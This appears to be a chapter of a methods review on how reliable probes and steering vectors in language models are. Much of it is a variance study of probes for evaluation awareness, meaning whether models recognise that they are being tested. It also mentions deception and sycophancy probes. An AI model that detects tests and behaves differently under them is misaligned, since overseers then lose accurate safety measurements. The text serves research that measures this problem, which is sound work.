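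The best position for detection depends on where the evidence is in the text. On real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's logistic regression probe for high stakes had an AUROC of 0.774 when they averaged over tokens and 0.686 when they used the last token. A conversation can become high-stakes at any point, so averaging picks up more of the evidence. For sycophancy on new maths questions, the difference of means did better with the last token (0.879 against 0.802), because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word. Bajwa and Poesio also left out the chat format's own tokens, which made up 53% of a high-stakes training example and were identical in both classes.

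Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, probed models for who performs an action in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave" (John leaves) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary leaves). In a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, the best accuracy was 0.85 with activations from both names, but 0.46 with activations from one name and the verb. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy was above 0.93 for every combination of positions. Poor accuracy with one set of positions therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

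Changing the token position doesn't always change the conclusion. When Noël switched from averaging over tokens to using the last token, the cosine between different pairs of framings fell only from 0.37 to 0.35, so averaging over the tokens of the framing text did not cause the disagreement.

Treating token position as a fixed facet limits a conclusion to the position used. Said and colleagues' results by language show that the better way of pooling tokens can also differ between datasets.

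### Choosing a layer

Most researchers choose a layer by scoring every layer and taking the best. If they report the winning score from the same data, it will usually be too high. Suppose that K layers have the same true AUROC, a, and that the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation s. The expected maximum is

a + c_K s

where c_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.0 for 4 layers, 1.5 for 10 and 1.9 for 20. With a = 0.75 and s = 0.03, the best of 20 layers would have an expected AUROC of about 0.81. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so 20 real layers count as fewer than 20 independent tries.

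Noël estimated this bias in the evaluation-awareness scores that Chaudhary and colleagues had published for 15 models. Each score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Chance and the search over layers accounted for a median of 30% of the reported score. The bias was about the same for small and large models, so subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.60 to 0.56.

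The bias can matter more in a small study. Lu and colleagues used 48 sentences and took the best accuracy over all layers and five combinations of token positions, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic. The accuracy of a probe that guesses at random would have a standard error of √(0.25/48) = 0.072. If the search amounted to ten independent tries, the best accuracy from guessing would average about 0.61. The best accuracy they report for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B is 0.604, so chance alone could explain that result.

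Hundia and colleagues, like Said and colleagues, avoided this bias by choosing the layer on one set of data and reporting the result on another. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies probes for whether a model's answer is correct, chose layers by their average score on held-out parts of the data instead of their training score. This avoids favoring layers that overfit, but the chosen layer's score would still be too high if a paper reported it on those same held-out parts.

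#### Unstable peaks

The position of the best layer can be much less reliable than its score. If ten layers have almost the same true AUROC, small errors determine which one scores highest. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, nearly a third of the model's layers. They chose layer 12 because it was the earliest to reach 1.000. That rule is sensible, but the result is weak evidence that the model represents deception at layer 12 in particular.

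Manek reported in 2026 that the relative depth of the best layer for evaluation awareness shifts with model size. Noël tested this by resampling the test items and finding the best layer again each time. Its position ranged across 26% of the layers at the median and 83% at most, with between 1 and 11 different layers ranking first. The depth may shift with size, but these estimates are too imprecise to show it. Noël recommends reporting how often each layer ranks first instead of only naming the best one.

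Noël had also recommended leaving out the first and last layers, but withdrew this advice because he had derived it from the same results that it appeared to improve. On held-out framings, the estimated effect on reliability ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, so leaving out those layers might raise or lower reliability.

#### Layer sweeps for steering

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports the best layer for a modified kind of steering vector on four tasks and three models. For refusal, the best layer was 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral. For sycophancy, it was 14, 14 and 19, in the same order. Each result is a single best layer, so some of these differences may be chance, but they don't support using one model's best layer in another.

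The common rule of steering at the middle layer can also fail completely. In a demonstration on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that steering there had no effect, while steering at a layer chosen with Billa's diagnostic redirected the models' completions. The diagnostic converts each layer's activations directly into next-token scores, as the model normally does only after the last layer, and checks whether the correct token already scores highest. Across 24 concept families and five models, its rank correlation with how well each layer steered was 0.63 to 0.92. Hundia and colleagues point out that the diagnostic requires a behaviour with a single correct token, which sycophancy, for example, doesn't have.

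They instead rank layers by how well the training examples separate along the steering vector. Their measure is the discriminability index

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average projections of the positive and negative examples, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances of those projections. It needs no further runs of the model. Because it uses the same examples that built the vector, d′ is somewhat too high at every layer, but the choice of a layer depends only on the order.

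Hundia and colleagues compared this shortcut with a full search over 22 layers and five steering strengths, which takes 110 runs per behaviour. The table shows the median share of the full search's improvement that the shortcut achieved.

| Vector built from | Layer with highest d′ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | 83% | 97% |
| Average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
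| Last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Last reply token | 33% | 90% |

Despite these medians, the layer with the highest d′ can perform much worse than the best layer. For hallucination in the Llama model, with vectors from the last prompt token, it scored 0.44 and the best layer scored 0.97. In the multiple-choice tests, the median difference in accuracy between the layer with the highest d′ and the best layer was 0.04. With 50 test questions, an accuracy of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.06, so it is often unclear which of the two layers is really better.

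A good layer for detection is also a poor guide to where an intervention will work. For high stakes and sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio's best steering layers were well before their best detection layers. When Lu and colleagues replaced activations with those from another sentence, the effect on answers peaked about ten layers after the probe's best layer in two instruction-tuned models, but at or near that layer in two base models.

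A probe that works on simple facts at a given layer can still fail on negated facts there. In experiments by Poulis and colleagues, a probe for simple facts had a nearly perfect AUROC from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, so it consistently scored false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A researcher who chose the first layer with a high AUROC on simple facts would therefore get a probe that fails on negated ones.

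These systematic differences are why the layer is best treated as fixed, provided that a retest repeats any search for it.

### Probe penalties and seeds

A difference of means has no training settings, but a logistic regression probe usually has a penalty on large weights. If the penalty is (α/2)|w|², the best weights satisfy

αw = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one, and pᵢ is the probe's predicted probability. As α grows, the weights shrink and every pᵢ approaches 0.5. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the right-hand side becomes proportional to the average positive activation minus the average negative one. A very heavy penalty therefore turns the probe into the difference of means. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the direction would move from (2, 1) with no penalty to (3, 0) with a very large one.

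Processing the activations before training can change this result. Bajwa and Poesio, for example, rescaled every coordinate to unit variance. With a heavy penalty, the trained weights, converted back to the original scale, then give a difference of means with each coordinate divided by its variance. The value of a penalty also means little without the scale of the activations and the exact formula. Bajwa and Poesio used a penalty of 10, Poulis and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 on unscaled activations, and Lu and colleagues used no penalty. These settings are fixed facets if a paper reports them in full; otherwise they are random facets, like other undocumented steps.

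The random seed sets a probe's starting weights. With a penalty, logistic regression has a single best solution, so the starting weights don't matter if training runs to the end. Without a penalty, they can have a lasting effect. Every update in ordinary gradient descent is a combination of the training activations, so training never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of those activations. With 48 examples in thousands of dimensions, that part makes up most of the starting weights. It has no effect on the training scores, but it adds noise to the scores of new examples. Lu and colleagues used Adam, a training method whose updates aren't exactly combinations of the training activations, and stopped after 100 passes through the data.

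They trained each probe with three seeds, and the accuracies below are for the layer and token positions with the best average.

| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.812 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
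| Gemma-4 E4B base | 0.604 | 0.479 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B instruct | 0.646 | 0.604 | 0.729 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the accuracies are stable, with a standard deviation of at most 0.064. They calculate the variance by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of seeds. The usual estimate divides by one less than the number of seeds, which raises the maximum standard deviation to 0.079.

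Whether this is stable enough depends on which models are compared. If we treat the seeds as nested in models, the variance components give a reliability of 0.93 for one seed across all seven models. For the three weakest models alone, it is 0.21, because they differ so little from one another. That second estimate is very rough, since it comes from three models with three seeds each, but the order of these models does change in the table. The instruct version of Gemma ranks above that of Llama with the first seed and below it with the second. All three seeds also used the same 48 sentences, so neither reliability figure includes the error from the choice of sentences.

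Seeds can matter much more when a probe is tested on other datasets. In *The Confidence Manifold*, the seed controlled both the data split and the random generation of answers. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the probe's AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but in tests of transfer to other datasets it rose to about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B.

A seed is a random facet, but it can control several sources of variation. In one experiment in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), the same seed set both the train-test split and the probe's starting weights. This gives a fair estimate of their combined effect, which was the aim, but it can't show whether a researcher should collect more examples or train the probe more carefully. To separate the two effects, a study would have to cross them by training probes from several sets of starting weights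 on each split.

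## A variance study of evaluation-awareness probes

If larger models are better at recognising tests, safety tests will become less informative as models grow. Two studies used probes to measure this trend and got opposite results. Noël applied generalizability theory to the probe score to find out how much of it comes from the model and how much from the wording of the prompts.

### Two studies with opposite trends

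Both studies use a method from *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). It starts with about 200 questions asking whether the model knows it is being tested, each with the options "Yes" and "No". The probe's direction is the average activation at one answer minus the average at the other. The researcher then projects the activations from 400 other prompts onto this direction. Half of these prompts are multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, which count as tests, and half are requests from real users, which count as deployment.

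A model's score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| across its layers, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5 regardless of which group has the higher projections.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, scored evaluation awareness in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The scores correlated at 0.60 with the logarithm of model size, and the researchers described the trend as a power law that could forecast the awareness of future models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, treat this result as established, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites it as a reason to expect the problem to last.

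Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, the best AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5 it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. Across all 11 models, Manek's published values correlate at −0.55 with log model size.

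Both correlations are imprecise. If the models were independent, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.13 to 0.85 for the upward trend and −0.87 to 0.08 for the downward one. Models from the same family aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Thirty-six wrappers around the same tasks

Noël placed each of six evaluation framings and six deployment framings around the same task text. One evaluation framing describes a session that human supervisors are watching for misconduct, and one deployment framing describes a private chat with an ordinary person that nobody records or grades. Each of the 36 pairings of an evaluation framing with a deployment framing is called a wrapper and gives one direction per model and layer.

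He scored these directions on the same 400 prompts as the two earlier studies. The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models. Here are their scores for three wrappers that share a supervision framing and differ only in deployment framing.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
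| Production API | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the agent framing, a researcher would conclude that awareness grows steadily with model size. With the private-chat framing, the smallest model has the highest score. Noël picked these three because their results conflict, but he also published the correlations for all 36 wrappers. Rows are evaluation framings and columns are deployment framings.

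| | Private chat | Coding | Support | API | Advice | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | −0.82 | 0.48 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Red team | −0.99 | −0.74 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Benchmark | 0.00 | −0.99 | 0.08 | 0.67 | −0.54 | −0.67 |
| Certification | −0.94 | −0.80 | −0.62 | −0.53 | −0.26 | 0.25 |
| Rubric | −0.70 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Leaderboard | −0.17 | 0.41 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

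Twenty-one correlations are positive and 15 are negative. Every row and column contains both signs, though the private-chat column's only positive value is less than 0.005.

### Could the signs be noise?

A wide range of correlations isn't surprising with only four models. If the scores were independent normal noise, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely. We would then expect about 18 wrappers with positive correlations and 18 with negative ones, with extremes near −0.95 and 0.95. The table looks much like that, so by itself it doesn't show that wording has a consistent effect.

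Noël therefore checked whether each wrapper's slope repeats on different items. He split the 400 prompts into random halves 20 times and fitted the 36 slopes separately in each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776. If the slopes differed only because of the choice of prompts, this correlation would be near zero. For the full set of prompts, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates a reliability of 2 × 0.776/1.776 = 0.874.

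The sign of a slope is less repeatable than its size, because a slope near zero can easily change sign. The two halves agreed on the sign 70% of the time across all wrappers, and 98% for the quarter with the steepest slopes. Noël discloses that he once changed his pass mark for sign agreement after seeing the results, which reversed the verdict. He now relies only on the slope correlation.

This check covers the choice of prompts but not the choice of models, because both halves use the same four. A wrapper's slope could therefore repeat across the halves because of a quirk in one model unrelated to its size. With the API framing, for example, the 3-billion-parameter model scores 0.247 and the 7-billion-parameter model scores 0.130, and a steady effect of size could not produce this pattern. The wording determines the trend across these four models, but four other models of the same sizes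 might give different trends.

### Variance components

For the variance analysis, Noël divided the 400 prompts into four blocks, so the design has two crossed facets, wrappers and blocks of items.

The model component is 0.8% of the total variance. For a study with one wrapper and one sample of items, as in current practice, Eρ² is 0.018 and Φ is 0.014. (With one wrapper and one block, Φ would simply equal the model's share, 0.008. The published coefficients are a little higher, apparently because they average over the four blocks.)

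Most of the trouble comes from the wrapper-by-model interaction, which is 13.4 times as large as the item-by-model interaction. To see why an interaction reorders models, consider the difference between models A and B under wrapper w, averaged over unlimited items:

(ν_A − ν_B) + (ν_Aw − ν_Bw)

The wrapper's own effect cancels out. The first bracket is the real difference between the models, which is the same for every wrapper. The second comes from the interaction and changes with the wrapper. If it has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude, the order of the models reverses.

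Noël calculates that even with unlimited items, Eρ² for one wrapper would be only 0.021. That limit equals σ²(m)/(σ²(m) + σ²(mw)), so the interaction variance is about 47 times the model variance. The second bracket is therefore typically about seven times as large as the first. If the effects are normally distributed, two models would rank in the same order under two randomly chosen wrappers about 51% of the time.

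The rankings show the same thing without a variance model. Noël computed Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 to 1, for the 36 rankings of the four models. It was 0.066, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.04 between pairs of wrappers. In simulated studies of the same shape where the models really differed, the median W was 0.740.

The models differ very little when their scores are averaged over all the wrappers. The averages span 0.023, compared with 0.102 for the scores Manek published for the same four models.

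The coefficients are rough because the model component is estimated from only four models, which gives it three degrees of freedom. Noël also built all 36 wrappers from 12 framings, so there are fewer than 36 independent wordings. The Eρ² of 0.018 is therefore imprecise, but the models would have to differ far more than they appear to before one wrapper could rank them.

### Twelve readings of one method

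Two teams that use the same wording still have to write code. Noël found four choices that the published descriptions leave open:

- which layers to include in the search for the maximum
- whether to leave out blank tokens and the token that marks the start of the text
- whether to shorten long prompts
- which line-break characters the prompt file uses

A separate design crossed 12 versions of the pipeline with models, wrappers and items. The pipeline version accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other component and about ten times as much as the model.

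The versions also reordered the models, so the choice of version affects comparisons within one paper. If each version had only raised or lowered all models' scores equally, only comparisons between papers would suffer. The coefficient for comparing models was 0.526 with the version held fixed, but 0.041 when the conclusion had to hold for other versions too. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.018 above, which comes from a different design. Noël wrote the 12 versions himself, so their exact share of the variance depends on which choices he included.

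Small formatting details can change the results. During his project, Windows line endings left in a data file changed how the models tokenised the text, which reversed the sign of a main result. Chaudhary and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates. The default template gave a much higher score than the other two. They used default templates throughout, arguing that developers optimise their models for them. This is reasonable, but the score still depends on the template as well as the model.

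### How similar the directions are

Noël also compared the directions themselves in ten models from four families, which gave the cosines of 0.9995 within a wrapper and 0.375 between wrappers. The direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from all the tasks, so adding tasks would barely change the direction.

This isn't true of every contrast set. When Noël applied the same check to the questions Manek released, the direction from a single question had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction. Noël's tasks cancel out because they are identical on both sides of the contrast, whereas Manek's questions vary in their surface form.

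Because the tasks cancel, the 36 directions have a simple structure. Let a_e be the average activation on the tasks with evaluation framing e, and b_d the average with deployment framing d. The direction is

v_ed = a_e − b_d

so all 36 directions come from just 12 averages. Each direction has a part common to every wrapper, a part that depends only on the evaluation framing and a part that depends only on the deployment framing. Noël estimates that these make up 27.3%, 39.9% and 31.5% of the direction variance. That leaves about 1% for particular combinations, as we should expect from a subtraction.

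These shares predict the cosine of 0.375. Any two wrappers share the common part, and two with a framing in common also share that framing's part. For any wrapper, the other 35 divide as follows.

| Framing in common | Number of wrappers | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framing | 5 | 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.672 |
| Deployment framing | 5 | 0.273 + 0.315 = 0.588 |
| None | 25 | 0.273 |

The average is (5 × 0.672 + 5 × 0.588 + 25 × 0.273)/35 = 0.375.

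A little over a quarter of a typical direction is common to all the wrappers, and nearly all the rest comes from the wording of its two framings. The common part is far too large to be due to chance. It might represent being evaluated, or something else that all six evaluation framings share, such as an official tone.

### Replications on Qwen3 and OLMo-2

Noël repeated the crossed design on six Qwen3 models and on four OLMo-2 models from a different developer. He ran the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off and on. The first row is recalculated so that its Eρ² is comparable with the others.

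| Models | Correlation with log size | Positive | Model share of variance | Eρ² | Wrapper-by-model ÷ item-by-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | −0.99 to 0.94 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | −0.62 to 1.00 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | −0.65 to 0.98 | 67% | 2.3% | 0.053 | 9.1 |
| OLMo-2 | −0.84 to 0.99 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

The slopes were as repeatable as before, with corrected split-half correlations between 0.85 and 0.90. In every family, the wrapper-by-model interaction was larger than the model component, and some slopes were positive while others were negative.

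The Qwen3 results are more convincing than those for Qwen2.5, because noise rarely produces an extreme correlation across six models. The highest correlation for any wrapper was 0.999 before rounding, and independent noise would produce one that high about once in a million tries. A researcher who happened to use that wrapper would have found an almost perfect scaling law, while another wrapper gives −0.62 for the same models.

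However, effect sizes vary a lot between families. OLMo-2 has an Eρ² of 0.263, which is poor but more than 20 times the Qwen2.5 value. Most correlations are positive in all three families, which is compatible with a weak upward trend that the wording often hides. This is only modest evidence for such a trend, because wrappers that share framings tend to give similar slopes. In Qwen3, four of the six evaluation framings gave the same sign with every deployment framing.

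Noël also used restricted maximum likelihood to analyse seven models from three families (Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2). The estimated variance between families was zero, and the coefficient for comparing families with one wrapper was 0.00002. Adding a fourth family, SmolLM2, raised the coefficient to 0.640. Noël rejects this improvement because every SmolLM2 model has fewer than 2 billion parameters, so family is confounded with size. The coefficient rose because the set of models was more varied, without any improvement in the measurement itself.

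### What happens to the published claims

Noël could correct only for the search over layers, and the upward trend remained afterward. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold with other wrappers, because testing this would mean rerunning all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters.

Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its scores didn't rise with model size. They suspected that the developers had trained these models on test data. Such contamination should raise a small model's score under every wrapper, but in Noël's design, small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under exactly half of them. Contamination is still possible, but it can't be identified from results with a single wrapper.

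Noël considers Manek's claim about the best layer's depth unresolved. He also doubts the published score for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which is no higher than a direction with scrambled labels would get.

His third verdict, that the opposite signs of the two trends are "a wrapper effect", goes further than his evidence. Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek appear to have used the same contrast set, the 203 questions from Nguyen and colleagues. If so, the choice of questions can't explain their disagreement. Excluding Qwen can't explain it either, because Manek's downward trend comes mainly from the other families. The correlation in Manek's data is about −0.95 over the five non-Qwen models and −0.12 for Qwen alone.

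The choice of models and the details of the code are more likely explanations. Singh and Chaudhary also used these questions and published AUROC for every layer of six models. Their values imply a correlation of about 0.92 between score and log model size. In Gemma 3, the score rises with model size from 0.12 to 0.25 to 0.29, while Manek's scores for Gemma 2 fall from 0.26 to 0.16 to 0.09. This may reflect a real difference between the two generations of Gemma or a difference between the two pipelines.

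The layer-by-layer values also show that a maximum can depend on a single layer. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's whole score comes from layer 13, where AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.44 at layers 12 and 14.

*Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an undated blog post, identifies a difference in how the two groups' code uses an instruction telling the model to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. Nguyen and colleagues included the instruction only when building the direction, while Chaudhary and colleagues also included it when scoring the 400 prompts. In the post's experiments, adding the instruction while building the direction lowered AUROC for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and raised it substantially for the 4-billion-parameter one. This interaction between prompt and model would steepen an upward trend.

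Noël studied the probe score rather than the ability to recognise tests, so these results don't settle whether larger models recognise tests more often. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, measured that ability more directly by asking 37 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size, while training a model to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17. A model's performance on this task was unrelated to its probe score (rank correlation −0.11), so the two may measure different things.

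### Were the wrappers unusually diverse?

Noël might have created the variance by making his framings more different from one another than any researcher would. He replies that both published correlations fall inside the range his wrappers produce. This defence is weak because his range covers 96% of all possible correlations, so nearly any result would fall inside it, and because the published values come from other sets of models.

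His table of correlations allows a better test. The private-chat framing is the most extreme, with five of the 15 negative correlations. Excluding it leaves 20 positive correlations and ten negative ones, so the upward trend becomes more common, but a researcher would still have a one-in-three chance of finding a downward trend.

Nguyen and colleagues also found large variation when they built directions from six contrast sets for one Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The best AUROC for each set, measured on the same 400 prompts, ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. This spread of 0.187 is nearly twice the 0.102 spread across the four Qwen2.5 models in Manek's data. However, the six sets differ in more than wording. One, for example, contrasts true and false statements. Because the comparison covers only one model, it also can't show whether changing the contrast set would change how models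 rank.

Nayan and colleagues provide evidence on reordering, though for the classification task rather than for probes. When they added a one-sentence system prompt stating that the model was being tested, AUROC fell for 21 of 35 models and rose for the other 14. The changes ranged from −0.102 for Phi-4 to 0.077 for a small Llama model.

Many prompt changes, however, barely affect a direction. Scherbakov and colleagues extracted their story-based directions with several prompt formats, and the average cosine between directions from different formats was 0.90 to 0.98, far above Noël's 0.375. But the changed text was the same on both sides of the contrast, as with the reworded questions of Poulis and colleagues, so it mostly cancelled out.

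Scherbakov and colleagues also found that directions for register, such as how formal a text is, were the most sensitive to format. Noël's framings range from official notices to descriptions of a casual chat, so differences in register may partly explain why they give different directions. Framings matched for register might therefore give more consistent directions. Running the crossed design on framings sampled from published studies would show how much variance researchers' actual choices produce, but nobody has done this yet.

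## Variation in steering effects across inputs, settings and graders

A steering vector can stay almost the same across extractions and still have very different effects on different inputs. When Braun and colleagues redrew a few hundred training examples, the vector hardly changed, yet steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of test questions. Their seven prompt types, by contrast, gave quite different vectors with similar average effects. Researchers therefore have to measure the stability of a vector and of its effect separately.

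### Steerability of a single input

Researchers can calculate steerability, the slope introduced earlier, for a whole dataset or for a single input. For input i,

sᵢ = Σₖ (λₖ − λ̄) mᵢ(λₖ) / Σₖ (λₖ − λ̄)²

where mᵢ(λₖ) is the logit difference on that input at strength λₖ, and λ̄ is the average strength. An input is anti-steerable if sᵢ is negative, so that steering towards the behaviour makes it less likely.

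Tan and colleagues use this slope, whereas Braun and colleagues call an input anti-steerable if adding the vector once lowers its logit difference. The two definitions can classify the same input differently. For example, if the logit difference is −3 at strength −1, 0 without steering and −1 at strength 1, the slope is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the input is steerable by the first definition. But adding the vector once lowers the logit difference from 0 to −1, so the input is anti-steerable by the second.

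The reason for variation between inputs is easiest to see for small strengths, where the logit difference changes by about λgᵢ·v. Here gᵢ is the gradient for input i, so sᵢ ≈ gᵢ·v. Let ḡ be the average gradient over inputs, and let v = μ + e as before, where μ is the ideal vector and e the sampling error. Then

sᵢ ≈ ḡ·μ + (gᵢ − ḡ)·μ + ḡ·e + (gᵢ − ḡ)·e

The first term is the average effect of the ideal vector. The second is how much its effect on input i differs from that average, and more training data does not reduce it. The last two come from error in the vector, so they shrink as the training set grows. Resampling the training examples gives information only about these last two, so a very repeatable vector can still be unreliable in use.

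If sᵢ is normally distributed over inputs, the share of anti-steerable inputs depends only on the ratio of its mean to its standard deviation. The mean is 1.9 standard deviations above zero if 3% of inputs are anti-steerable, but only 0.43 above if one third are. Increasing λ multiplies the mean and standard deviation of the steering effect by the same factor, so it won't reduce the share of anti-steerable inputs as long as the linear approximation holds.

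### Forty datasets and two models

Before 2024, researchers mostly reported the average effect of steering. Tan and colleagues were the first to analyse the effect for each input. They tested two chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality traits and behaviours relevant to AI risk.

Steerability varied widely across inputs in every dataset. Some inputs in each dataset were anti-steerable, meaning they had negative steerability, and in several datasets almost half were. When a dataset's median steerability was high, the values usually formed a single cluster around it. Datasets with low medians more often had two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, and the average of a two-cluster dataset describes almost none of its inputs.

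Part of the variance came from how the questions presented their answers. In some datasets, steering worked better when option A showed the behaviour, and in others when B did. Many questions also had "Yes" and "No" as options, and steering usually worked better when "Yes" showed the behaviour. Suppose steerability is 2 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and −1 when "No" does. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.5, which looks like a weak positive effect even though half of the inputs are anti-steerable.

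Tan and colleagues found these biases even though they had balanced the letters and the Yes/No answers in the training data, so balancing doesn't solve the problem. Correcting for a model's general preference for "Yes" doesn't solve it either, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer, not in the model's answer before steering. These biases explained much of the variance in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

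They also extracted vectors under one prompt and applied them under another, for example with an added instruction to show the behaviour or avoid it. Datasets on which steering worked well under the original prompt usually did well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the average effect was smaller, especially for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly, with a rank correlation between transfer and the difference in behaviour of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This is a practical drawback because people usually want steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't already show.

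### Predicting which behaviours steer well

In 2025, Braun and colleagues repeated the per-input analysis on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets with the same Llama model. The share of anti-steerable inputs ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They found two properties of the training examples that predict this share.

One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference dᵢ for each training pair. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the earlier example, where tr Σ was 31 times |μ|², vectors from separate sets of 250 pairs had an expected cosine of 0.89. By the square-root rule, the difference for a single pair has a typical cosine of only 0.18 with μ, an angle of about 80 degrees. Averaging can thus produce a stable vector from pairs whose differences are only weakly aligned with one another.

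The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the vector, measured by d′, the index that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers. The two classes formed tight, separate clusters in the datasets where steering worked best and overlapped in those where it worked worst. The two predictors correlate with each other, so they are not independent evidence. Researchers can compute both from the training activations before steering, but both describe a whole dataset and can't identify the inputs on which steering will go wrong.

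Braun concludes in his thesis that steering is unreliable when a behaviour doesn't correspond to a straight direction, because a steering vector adds the same shift to every activation. That would explain the results, but so would other possible causes that Tan and colleagues raise, such as poor training examples or a dataset that mixes behaviours the model represents separately. All of these would lower directional agreement. The evidence for the predictors also comes from only one model and multiple-choice answers, so it's unclear how well they would work for free text.

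### Variation across models

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because the datasets ranked similarly in both of their models (rank correlation 0.77, or 0.59 under changed prompts). In generalizability theory, behaviours are the objects of measurement here and models are a facet. A correlation of 0.77 is a fairly good reliability for ranking behaviours from a single model, but it comes from only two models. Steering effects could also be much weaker in one model than in the other without lowering the correlation, which depends only on rank order.

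Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested many more models, but with three other methods:

- DoLa, tested on 10 models, changes how a model picks its next token. It favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, and it uses no steering vector.
- Function vectors, tested on 36 models, are sums of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The researcher adds the sum to the activations.
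- Task vectors are activations from a prompt that contains worked examples of a task. The researcher puts one in place of the activation in a prompt without examples.

DoLa had previously looked effective on the first generation of Llama. In the new tests, it raised that model's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models, only Pythia improved, while five stayed the same and three got worse. Qwen 2 72B, one of those three, fell from 44% to 39%.

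Function vectors and task vectors are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt, so Da Silva and colleagues compared the accuracy of each method with the accuracy the same model reached when given five examples. They used 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which a method exceeded a given share of the five-example accuracy.

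| Method | Half | 75% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are best-case results, because each combination counts at its best layer, and the second row also uses the best of many strengths and numbers of heads. The best layer and strength varied widely between models. Training a base model to be a chat assistant tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors worse, so even the ranking of the two methods can depend on the model. These findings don't directly contradict Tan and colleagues' result, since the methods and tasks differ, but they are a good reason to doubt that two models are enough.

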